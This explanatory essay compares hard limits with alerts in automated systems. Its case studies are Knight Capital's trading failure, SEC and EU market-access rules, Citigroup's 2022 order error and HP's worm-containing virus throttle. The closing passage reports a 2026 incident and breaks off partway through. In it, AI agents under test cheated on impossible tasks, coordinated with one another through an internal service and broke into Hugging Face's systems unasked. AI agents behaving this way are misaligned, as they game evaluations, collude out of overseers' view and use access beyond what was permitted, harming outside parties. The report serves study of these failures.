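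Trying to stop the faulty trading, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then handled the flagged orders on those servers too, and the faulty trading sped up. A hard limit on the firm's total position would have covered all eight servers and would not have depended on the technicians finding the right cause.

### What the market access rule requires

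The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011, a year before the failure. The rule applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange or that lets customers do so in its name.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) gives the rule's original text. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to do two things before an order reaches the market:

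- reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold, set in advance, for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- reject orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate other orders

The first of these is a hard limit on each customer's total trading and, separately, on the broker's total trading, so trading through several desks or servers does not raise the limit. The second catches individual errors, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 that should have been for 2,000 shares at $2.

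When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) gave an example to show why the controls had to be automatic. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and people take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. For an alert to work, someone would have to see it and stop the program within seconds, so the SEC required software to block the orders. It suggested alerts only as an optional warning that a customer or the broker was approaching a threshold.

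Some firms asked the SEC to let them count completed trades instead of orders, which would have meant fewer false stops. In many trading strategies, firms send large numbers of orders and expect only a few to be filled, so counting every order in full overstates the risk. The SEC insisted on counting orders but allowed brokers to discount them based on how likely they were to be filled.

This concession weakens the limit in the worst case. Suppose a firm has a threshold of $10 million, and its model predicts that 5 per cent of its orders will be filled. It can then have $200 million of orders in the market at once. If a fault makes the program offer unusually good prices, which most traders would accept, all the orders could be filled, leaving the firm with a $200 million position. The SEC told firms to keep checking their models' accuracy, but a model based on normal trading may still be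 wrong when the program malfunctions.

A broker may also divide a limit among exchanges. If a customer has a total limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of $200,000 on each. Each limit must stay fixed to guarantee that the customer keeps within the total, so the broker can't move unused allowance from one exchange to another. Khan's library split a budget among sub-agents in the same way and had the same drawback of blocking actions that the total would have allowed.

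The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these limits. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, and some relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own checks. The SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself". A broker can use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer, but only the broker may adjust the thresholds. This is close to Anderson's requirement that users be unable to tamper with the reference monitor.

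The rule does not set the thresholds. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of its staff, says a broker should be able to show how its threshold "meaningfully limits" its exposure. A $100 billion threshold would hardly limit the exposure of a firm of Knight's size. The staff also allow manual checks for an order that a person takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automated.

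### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The SEC's rule describes what a broker's controls must achieve. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists the controls that investment firms must have if they use algorithms to trade, including both hard limits and alerts. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, still based its guidance on this regulation in February 2026.

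The table sets out what each control is for and how it would probably have affected a fault like Knight's, in which the trades averaged about 100 shares each:

| Control | Purpose | Effect on a fault like Knight's |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Block orders at unreasonable prices | Little, unless prices moved a long way |
| Maximum value and volume per order | Block a single huge order, such as a typing error | None, because each order was small |
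| Maximum number of messages | Prevent a flood of new, changed or cancelled orders | Would stop it, if set low enough |
| Throttle on repeated executions | Disable a strategy that keeps repeating | Would stop it until a person intervened |
| The firm's own risk thresholds | Keep total exposure within what the firm can bear | Would stop it |
| Real-time alerts | Tell staff about unexpected trading | Would warn staff while trading continued |
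| Kill function | Let staff cancel all unfilled orders at once | Would cancel waiting orders, but not completed trades |
| Post-trade controls | Keep track of actual positions and risk | Would show the size of the problem |

With the throttle, the system switches itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Most rate limits lack this lasting stop. The throttle's effect depends on whether the limit applies to each order or to the whole system. If a firm allowed 50 executions for each parent order, Knight's 212 orders could have led to at most 10,600 trades instead of 4 million. A single limit of 10,600 for all of SMARS would have stopped the fault just as early, but it would also have interrupted normal business, because a program with 1 per cent of the US market would soon reach that limit in ordinary trading.

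As under the SEC's rule, firms must count every order in their calculations as soon as they send it. They must block orders that would compromise their own risk thresholds, though the regulation requires a firm-wide limit only "where appropriate". In exceptional cases, a firm may release a blocked order if its risk managers check it and a designated person approves it.

An alert must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers it. At Knight's average rate, the position would have grown by about $12 million in that time. The regulation sets no deadline for the response and requires only that action be taken "as soon as possible". Each further minute would have added almost $150 million.

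Other provisions deal with the delay after an alert. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch the trading as it happens. To use the kill function, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knight's staff could not do this for the positions in the 33 Account.

The EU also requires limits outside the firm. Under *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of its rules for trading venues, exchanges must enforce price collars and cap the value and volume of each order. These limits still work when the firm's software is broken. They would not have helped Knight much, because its orders were individually small and no single exchange could see what Knight was sending to the others.

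A limit on each order also fails when an algorithm keeps sending new ones. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed their parent, citing "possible loops of the executing algorithm". Power Peg lost its check on the total of child orders in 2005. The briefing is not binding. It follows a 2024 review which found that most firms had built in such controls, but that their practices were "not always robust".

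### Testing a limit that is rarely reached

Knight had reviewed its controls to comply with the market access rule, and the staff involved concluded they were adequate. According to the SEC, in the first review they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Listing the existing controls could not show which ones were missing, and the list was unlikely to include a counter in code that nobody used.

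Later reviews had the same weakness. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The written description of the controls was so incomplete that reviewers spent much of their time correcting it. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of stating that the controls complied. The SEC accepts that this was a drafting error.

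Knight had also received a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its recovery systems, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether anything would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

A useful test of a limit has to try to exceed it. Suppose a tester gives SMARS an order for 500 shares, and a simulated exchange fills 400 of them. SMARS should keep sending orders, which it does even if its counter is broken, so the faulty version from 2005 would have passed this test. If the exchange instead fills all 500 and offers more, the faulty version buys a 501st share and fails. To test an agent's limit of 1,000 record changes, a tester can have it attempt a 1,001st change on a copy of the database.

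Firms must repeat the test when the code changes, even if nobody meant to change the limit. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to an algorithm's logic, thresholds, kill function or alert triggers. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Knight's 2005 change was easy to overlook because it was meant to make the counter available to a different application.

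A second counter can catch a failure between tests if it shares no code with the first. Comparing the orders entering and leaving SMARS would have caught Knight's failure. Knight could also have deleted Power Peg when it stopped using it in 2003, so the flag would have had no old function to start on the eighth server.

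## Citigroup in 2022: hard blocks and warnings on the same order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders worth $444 billion. Hard limits, overridable limits and alerts all acted on these orders within minutes, so their effects on the same mistake can be compared. Hard limits stopped more than half of the orders by value, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

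Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup and fined it a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, traced the orders through each system in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, covered four years of weaknesses in Citigroup's trading controls in its own *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup settled and, according to the FCA, did not dispute the regulator's findings.

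### A number in the wrong field

The trader's desk sold clients products that follow the value of a share index. That morning a client asked to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares worldwide. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares, so the trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling the European shares in the index through a basket, a set of orders with one for each company's shares.

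The desk's order system, PTE, had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large.

The trader did check the size, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, so PTE used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for this sale. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

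The table gives the sequence in London time:

| Time | Event | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| 08:56 | Hard limits refuse some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and confirms the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| 08:56 | The next system refuses orders because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
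| 08:56:40 | A trading algorithm starts selling | 284 | $189 billion |
| By 09:10:30 | Automatic controls suspend orders that have begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| By 09:10:30 | Orders that no control has suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels everything; shares sold so far | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
| 09:31 | A monitoring team sends its first email about the orders | – | – |

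The seven refusals before the algorithm occurred because some markets were closed for a bank holiday, not because of the size of the orders.

Citigroup sold only a small part of the $189 billion because the trader had chosen an algorithm that divides each order into small pieces and sells them over the day, following the usual pattern of trading. The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute on average. Its purpose was to trade at a good average price, but it also worked as a rate limit. An algorithm that sold as fast as possible might have done far more damage in the same 14 minutes.

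### A limit on each order, but none on the basket

Citigroup called its hard limits hard blocks and its overridable limits soft blocks. PTE's two hard blocks for the London desk refused any individual order above $2 billion or 200 million shares.

A limit on each order does not limit a basket of hundreds of orders. With 349 orders, the first hard block allowed a total of $698 billion (349 × $2 billion), well above the trader's mistaken $444 billion basket. If the basket had been spread evenly, each order would have been about $1.3 billion and none would have reached that block. The hard blocks worked as well as they did because a few large companies dominate the index. The 58 refused orders averaged $4.3 billion each.

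A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013. On the day of the incident its limit was $4 billion, and the mistaken basket was 111 times that size. Both regulators describe this block as the primary control against this kind of mistake, but Citigroup had never added it to the version of PTE that the London desk used.

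PTE could compare the number of shares in an order with the average number of those shares traded in a day. A hard block refused orders sent directly to exchanges if they were above 95 per cent of that average. Orders that went through Citigroup's algorithms, like the ones in this basket, had only a soft block at 30 per cent. The FCA concluded that the 95 per cent block would also have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

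This limit is better than a fixed dollar amount because it adjusts to each company. Suppose investors trade $100 million of a company's shares on a normal day. A fixed $2 billion limit would not block an order to sell $600 million of them, even though that is six times the daily volume and would probably push the price down sharply.

PTE also rejected only the orders that triggered a hard block and let the trader send the rest. The remaining basket was no longer a sensible hedge because it lacked the largest companies in the index. If one rejection had cancelled the whole basket, the existing hard blocks would have prevented the incident. A database row limit works this way when it rolls back an entire statement. The drawback is that a fault in one small order would hold up hundreds of good ones.

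### 711 messages and one click

The soft blocks had much lower thresholds of $50 million for an order, 30 per cent of the average daily volume, and $100 million for a whole basket. These were reasonable thresholds for catching the mistake, because the intended basket was below $100 million and its orders would have averaged about $166,000.

PTE listed every breach in one pop-up window of 711 messages, of which 65 concerned hard blocks and the rest soft ones. The window showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling, and chose to override.

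The warning about the basket's total should have been the most useful, but according to the PRA it was at the bottom of the list. It also lacked a figure, because PTE couldn't calculate the total without the same missing data feed. One fault had disabled both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up. A limit that rejects an order when it can't calculate the order's value avoids this problem, but it also stops legitimate trading whenever the feed fails.

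But poor design only partly explains the override. After the first pop-up, PTE displayed a second one headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which gave the number of remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion. The trader, whom the Bank of England described as experienced, clicked "OK". The second box was short and its figure was correct, yet it worked no better than the list of 711 messages.

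An earlier incident suggests that dismissing warnings had become a habit. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up of this kind and sent a basket with unintended price limits, causing a minor loss. The trader said the warning appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings.

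Citigroup had little way of knowing how well its soft blocks worked. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether overrides in PTE were appropriate. A simple measure would have been the share of warnings that led a trader to cancel or correct an order. If traders override nearly all warnings, either the thresholds produce too many false ones or the traders have stopped reading them.

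The German regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German business €12.975 million for failing to have effective trading limits and to prevent erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The business later said that the matter arose from "an individual error", as quoted in Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*.

The disciplinary committee of the Nasdaq Helsinki stock exchange also emphasized the system in its ruling, which appears in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. The committee called the trader's slip a mistake that could easily happen again, and judged controls inadequate if one trader can bypass consecutive warnings. It accepted Citigroup's argument that improving a control afterwards does not prove that the old one was inadequate. But Citigroup's New York desk had already been using the missing limit for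 nine years, which is better evidence of inadequacy than the later improvement.

At Citigroup, the person who made the mistake also decided whether the warnings mattered. Requiring a second person to approve large overrides, as the EU's rules do for blocked orders, would have made it harder to override the warnings by mistake.

### The alerts

The alerts were fast and accurate. Within six seconds of the algorithm starting, the system that ran it, CitiSmart, had generated 284 information alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The orders averaged $666 million, far above that threshold. If someone had stopped the selling within two minutes, then at the average pace Citigroup would have sold roughly $200 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion.

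The team that normally watched these alerts was on scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 08:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, the team had handed its duties to a desk that mainly looked after orders from outside clients. That desk did not pass on any of the 284 alerts or report the many suspensions that followed.

When share prices fell, staff on the covering desk answered clients' questions about the fall, called Citigroup's trading desks and searched the news for a cause. The PRA notes that the staff's monitoring system linked all the alerts to a single desk and trader. After the trader had cancelled the orders, a senior manager told the staff that Citigroup was responsible.

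A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets through a system called HALO, which received a selection of alerts from other systems. HALO filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts (which the FCA's notice sometimes calls information alerts). The remaining eight covered only a small part of the basket's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

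Filtering can reduce false alerts, but this filter kept eight messages and wrongly discarded the ones covering most of the value at risk. Grouping the alerts into one message, reporting that a single trader had 284 unusually large orders worth $189 billion, would have made them easier to act on than 284 separate messages or the eight that remained.

Citigroup had already had a similar problem in May 2018, when staff missed an alert about a rejected sale because their system did not link the sale to a matching purchase or put the largest orders first. Citigroup lost $2.7 million and concluded in its own review that alerts should be ranked by value.

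Nasdaq also noticed the fall in prices and tried to call the person Citigroup had registered as its head of trading, but that person no longer held the post. According to Finextra, Nasdaq learned the cause almost an hour after the cancellation, and only because it had kept contacting Citigroup.

### A limit that rose from 5 to 15 per cent

CitiSmart also suspended an order if the share price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup set this limit at 5 per cent in January 2015. The desk responsible raised it to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident.

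The increase was reasonable in a market where many shares move by 5 per cent in a morning, because the old limit would have suspended a lot of legitimate orders. But by May 2022 that reason was two years old. Under the higher limit, Citigroup's algorithm could keep selling a share that cost $100 when the order arrived until its price reached $85, instead of $95.

This control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion that day. The main Swedish index fell by about 8 per cent and the Finnish one by about 7 per cent, so many shares there probably passed the old limit without coming near the new one. The PRA concluded that a 5 per cent limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold, though it gave no estimate. Even at 5 per cent, the control acts only after the price has moved and some of the harm to other investors has happened.

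Linklaters advises firms to monitor such a limit, adjust it to current conditions, and have someone confirm that both are being done. A firm could also give every temporary increase an expiry date. Citigroup's 15 per cent limit stayed in force unless someone decided to lower it. If it had reverted to 5 per cent after three months, Citigroup would have had to make a new decision to keep it high.

Another Citigroup limit changed far more often. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size allowed in CitiQuote, a system that quotes prices to clients. At least 31 of these raised the maximum. The changes required approval from a risk committee, but the traders did not know this, and the system let them make the changes without approval. Linklaters recommends setting permissions so that traders cannot make such changes alone.

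Staff can also remove a limit without meaning to. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in the program that routes orders to exchanges, because another system already performed it. A bug disabled several other checks at the same time, including one against duplicate orders. In May the program began sending orders in one company's shares at about 600 a second, and it generated 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert, because the check that would have triggered one was disabled.

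An independent review ordered by the PRA after the 2022 incident found that Citigroup had tested each system separately. Nobody had tested what happened in later systems when a trader overrode a soft block. Running an oversized basket through a copy of all the systems, and clicking past the warnings as a trader might, could have revealed that there was no limit on the total.

### How the selling stopped

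The automatic suspensions were the last hard limits to take effect. Most of them appear to have come from a cap on the rate of orders, which the algorithm exceeded because of the size of the basket. A suspended order stayed suspended until a member of staff released it. But 283 of the 284 orders had already sold some shares by the time of the cancellation, and the 42 that were not suspended could have kept trading all day.

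Those 42 orders were worth $24.6 billion. Citigroup lost about 3.4 cents for each dollar of shares it sold by mistake, so at the same rate, filling the 42 orders would have cost about $840 million more. The true figure is unknowable, since prices might have fallen further or other controls might have blocked the orders, but the trader clearly prevented a much larger loss by cancelling them.

The trader discovered the mistake without help from an alert. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check, according to the PRA, that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The screen should have shown about $1.1 billion in shares owned, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. About 11 of the 14 minutes between the order and the cancellation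 had passed before anyone noticed the problem.

The hard blocks and suspensions stopped 93 per cent of the basket by value. This figure overstates the harm they prevented, because no market could have absorbed $444 billion of sales in a day at near-normal prices. The remaining few per cent still moved prices in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

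Citigroup changed four limits in the following days:

| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards | Likely effect on the mistaken basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block on a whole basket | None in London | $4 billion, from 13 May | Would have stopped all of it |
| Hard block on each order's value | $2 billion | $250 million, from 5 May | Would have stopped more orders |
| Hard block on each order's share of daily volume | None for orders sent to algorithms | 95%, from 13 May | Would have stopped all of it |
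| Price move that suspends an order | 15% | 5%, from 5 May (PRA) or 6 May (FCA) | Would have suspended more orders |

Lowering the limit on each order to $250 million would not have been enough by itself. Of the 291 orders that passed the old hard blocks, those under the new limit would still have gone through, and together they could have been worth tens of billions of dollars.

The limit on the whole basket is much more effective, but $4 billion is still 69 times the amount the trader meant to sell. A trader who typed an extra zero would create a $580 million basket, which would pass that block and probably the others too. A soft block at $100 million would produce a warning, and the outcome would again depend on whether the trader read it. Citigroup can't simply lower the hard block to $100 million, because the desk handles legitimate trades much larger than that, including the $1.1 billion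 client trade behind the 2022 basket. It could require a second person to approve baskets between $100 million and $4 billion.

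## The virus throttle: limiting how many new machines a computer can contact

The number of new machines a computer contacts each second distinguishes normal activity from harm much more clearly than the size of Citigroup's baskets did. In the early 2000s, researchers at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol limited this number with a program called a virus throttle. It was meant to contain worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers with little or no human help.

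Matthew Williamson, one of the researchers, told ITBusiness.ca that the work dated back to the Code Red and Nimda outbreaks of 2001. Code Red infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). Antivirus software recognised a worm by a piece of its code, called a signature, so it could not stop a new worm until specialists had written a signature for it. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson argued that worms spread far faster than people could respond, and proposed an automatic limit that needed no signature.

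The limit relies on worms trying to reach as many different machines as they can, as fast as they can, while healthy computers contact new machines slowly and keep returning to the same ones. In March 2003 the Hewlett-Packard team reported in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin that a healthy computer contacts about one new machine a second, while Nimda tried 300 to 400 and Slammer, a worm that had appeared that January, sent 850 packets a second.

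The throttle stops an infected computer from passing a worm on but does not keep the computer from catching one, so it mostly protects other people's machines.

### A short list, a queue and a halt

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version. It handles each attempt to open a connection as follows:

1. The throttle compares the destination with a list of up to five machines that the computer has recently contacted.
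2. If the destination is on the list, the connection goes ahead at once. If it is new but the list has a free place, the throttle adds it and also lets the connection through.
3. If the destination is new and the list is full, the request joins a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest entry anyway, which leaves room for one new machine.
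5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

The throttle counts new machines, not connections, so a browser can open fifty connections to one website and take up only one place on the list. If a page needs files from three new servers, the first request usually goes through immediately and the other two follow within about two seconds.

A worm that tries *v* new machines a second adds *v* requests to the queue each second, and the throttle removes one. The queue therefore reaches 100 after about

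100 ÷ (*v* − 1) seconds.

At 20 attempts a second this is 5.3 seconds. Because the throttle releases one request a second, about five connections escape before the halt.

The throttle combines a hard limit with a detector. The release rate limits the harm from the first second, before the worm has been detected, and a long queue is then evidence of a worm. A detector that waited for 100 attempts without delaying them would have let all 100 out by the time it fired, whereas the throttle would still be holding nearly all of them.

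The limit would help even if the detector only alerted a person, just as a speed cap helped with the records agent. If an administrator took five minutes to disconnect a computer whose worm tried 120 new machines a second, the limit would let through about 300 attempts instead of 36,000.

The combination also makes a false stop less disruptive. A legitimate program that briefly exceeds the rate waits a second or two instead of failing, and only a long backlog leads to a halt. The halt does not expire by itself. The team suggested in Virus Bulletin that the throttle should then contact the user or an administrator.

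### How quickly it stopped worms

Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle on an isolated network in a locked laboratory. They used the real Nimda worm and a test worm that they could set to any speed. The test worm could "infect" only machines on which they had already installed it, so it could not escape. They also tested a version of the throttle for the type of traffic that Slammer used. The table combines average results from Twycross and Williamson and Virus Bulletin:

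| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until the halt | Connections that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106.1 seconds | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.2 seconds | 11 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.3 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
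| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The formula fits the results for slower worms well. The fastest worms filled the queue sooner than the formula predicts, probably because they sent their attempts in bursts. Nimda's speed is uncertain, since Twycross and Williamson give it as 120 attempts a second in their results but about 200 in their discussion.

A faster worm does less harm under the throttle, though not under an alert, because it fills the queue sooner while the release rate stays the same. The most successful worm in the table made only two attempts a second.

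The laboratory set-up made the throttle harder for the worm to attack. Nimda infected Windows, which ran inside a virtual machine, while the throttle ran in the Linux system underneath, where the worm could not easily reach it. On an ordinary desktop both would run in the same system, and the team acknowledged in Virus Bulletin that a worm might switch the throttle off, as a recent virus called Bugbear had begun to do with firewalls and antivirus software. Anderson's tamper-proof condition addresses the same risk. The researchers preferred to disguise the software or move the throttle into the network. Their program could already run on a gateway, because it kept a separate list and queue for each computer whose traffic passed through.

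### How many machines need a throttle

Another experiment measured how far Nimda spread through a network of 16 machines. The researchers infected one machine and varied how many of the 16 had throttles, with ten runs for each number. Twycross and Williamson report these averages:

| Machines with a throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
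| 4 | Little change | About 75% |
| 8 | Little change | Less than half |
| 12 | About half infected after 20 minutes | About 10% |
| 16 | No spread | Fell quickly to zero |

The two accounts of this work disagree about the case with 12 throttles. Twycross and Williamson wrote that the worm had not reached every machine after more than 70 minutes. In Virus Bulletin, the team wrote that the worm infected all of them in about an hour. They also estimated the traffic at a quarter of the original level instead of a tenth.

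Partial protection slowed the infection so little because a machine with a throttle can still catch the worm, and a single infected machine without one can keep attacking the others for as long as it runs. The test was also harsh, since Nimda prefers nearby addresses and all 16 machines were on the same small network. In the researchers' mathematical model, which included signatures and clean-up, outbreaks did much less damage when at least 50 to 60 per cent of machines had throttles.

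The throttles reduced traffic more than they reduced infections, which matters because worms also did harm by overloading networks. Eight throttles hardly delayed the infection but cut traffic by more than half.

### The effect on ordinary work

In a trial reported in Virus Bulletin, three people used throttled computers for two months and made about 82,000 connections. The throttle let 97.8 per cent through without delay and held 1.7 per cent for one second. The longest delay, five seconds, happened once. The users did not notice the delays. During this normal work, the queue never grew beyond five requests, one-twentieth of the 100 that would trigger a halt.

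Three users are too few to show how often the throttle would interrupt people with less typical habits. The researchers also replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network through a simulator, and Twycross and Williamson report, as a preliminary result, that the throttle never misidentified legitimate traffic as a worm.

Some computers need other settings or cannot use the throttle at all. Web crawlers, network scanners, notification services and the servers that look up internet addresses all contact many new machines quickly, as a worm does. If a worm that used the same type of traffic infected one of them, no throttle would contain it. Servers that mostly respond to other machines should cause less trouble, because they open few connections themselves.

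The right limit also depends on the type of traffic. A list of five machines and a limit of one new machine a second suited web browsing. Williamson designed a separate throttle for email, for which the team suggested a list of about 20 addresses and a limit of one new address every ten minutes. This allows up to 144 new addresses a day, but a virus that emailed everyone in a large address book would quickly build up a queue. The researchers found it hard to throttle two of the services that Windows computers used to find each other and share files, because these sent bursts of traffic to so many machines.

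Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several rate limiters on real traffic and recorded attacks from a sizable network. Limits based on DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, had substantially lower error rates than limits based on other traffic statistics. A person normally reaches a new website by its name, which requires a DNS lookup, while a worm that picks numerical addresses at random doesn't need one.

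### How fast a detection-based response had to be

Without a limit on each machine, defenders have to detect a worm and block it before it spreads widely. Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and ten attempts a second from each infected one. They ran at least 100 simulations for each setting and looked for the reaction time that would keep infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable computers after 24 hours, with 95 per cent confidence.

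One method was to block all traffic from each computer known to have the worm. This worked if every block took effect within 20 minutes of the infection. The worm chose at random among about 4.3 billion addresses, so roughly one attempt in 11,900 reached a vulnerable computer. At ten attempts a second, an infected computer took about 1,190 seconds on average, or 20 minutes, to find one. If defenders block each infected computer sooner, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out.

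The other method was to identify the worm's code and block any message that contained it. This gave defenders two hours to act, because one filter stopped every copy of the worm, including those on infected computers they did not yet know about.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, limiting infections to 10 per cent required blocking individual computers within 3 minutes, or filtering by signature within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, the time for filtering fell to 2 minutes. Evidence from Code Red indicated that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours, and most infected computers remained vulnerable until 16 days after the outbreak. Moore and colleagues concluded that the response had to be automatic.

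These times also assume that every network takes part and learns of the worm at once. In a more realistic simulation, the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, which covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. A worm making 100 attempts a second infected 18 per cent of vulnerable computers even when the providers reacted in under a second, because it kept spreading along the remaining routes.

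The same odds show why a halt after a few seconds is so effective. An infected computer would need about 11,900 attempts to find a victim, but at Code Red's speed the throttle stops it after about 11. If every computer had a throttle, only about one infected computer in 1,100 would infect another.

Moore and colleagues were less optimistic about Williamson's proposal, writing that a throttle on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that the worm would still grow exponentially. They described only the rate limit. Twycross and Williamson added the halt at 100 requests when they built the throttle, and it can end an outbreak if the worm exceeds the rate limit.

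### Worms that stay below the limit

A worm that contacts just under one new machine a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle neither delays nor detects it. Moore and colleagues' conclusion is right for such a worm. It can make about 86,400 attempts a day from each infected computer, enough to infect about seven others if its attempts succeed as often as Code Red's did.

The model that Moore and colleagues use shows how much time this gives defenders. If *r* is the number of attempts per second and *N* the number of vulnerable computers, infections first grow at the rate

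β = *r* × *N* ÷ 2³².

Starting from one computer, the worm reaches half of the vulnerable ones after about ln(*N*) ÷ β seconds. With *N* = 360,000, this takes about 4 hours at ten attempts a second and 42 hours at one a second. The team argued in Virus Bulletin that other defences already dealt with slow worms. An extra day and a half would help the people writing signatures, but somebody would still have to notice the worm by some means other than the throttle.

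The limit also applies to each computer separately, so 1,000 computers infected by a slow worm can together contact almost 1,000 new machines a second without any of them exceeding the limit.

A worm that chooses its targets is even more dangerous. Moore and colleagues discuss "flash worms", hypothetical worms that carry a complete list of vulnerable computers and so waste no attempts on other addresses. Even with a throttle on every machine, if each infected computer infected one more every second, the number infected would double every second and pass 360,000 after 19 seconds. This assumes that each infection takes effect immediately and that the copies divide the list among themselves.

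A limit on contacting new machines would still cap how many systems an AI agent could reach in a given time, provided the agent could not bypass the limit. The queue would be a much less reliable detector, because an agent can stay below the permitted rate and choose targets it expects to be able to break into.

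## The Hugging Face attack of 2026: many agents acting together

A limit on each AI agent does not cap what many agents do together. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the events, the alerts and the company's response. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, so almost all the evidence on alerts and limits comes from OpenAI.

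### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without direct internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. These counts are approximate because METR used an AI model to classify transcripts that were too long for its staff to read in full.

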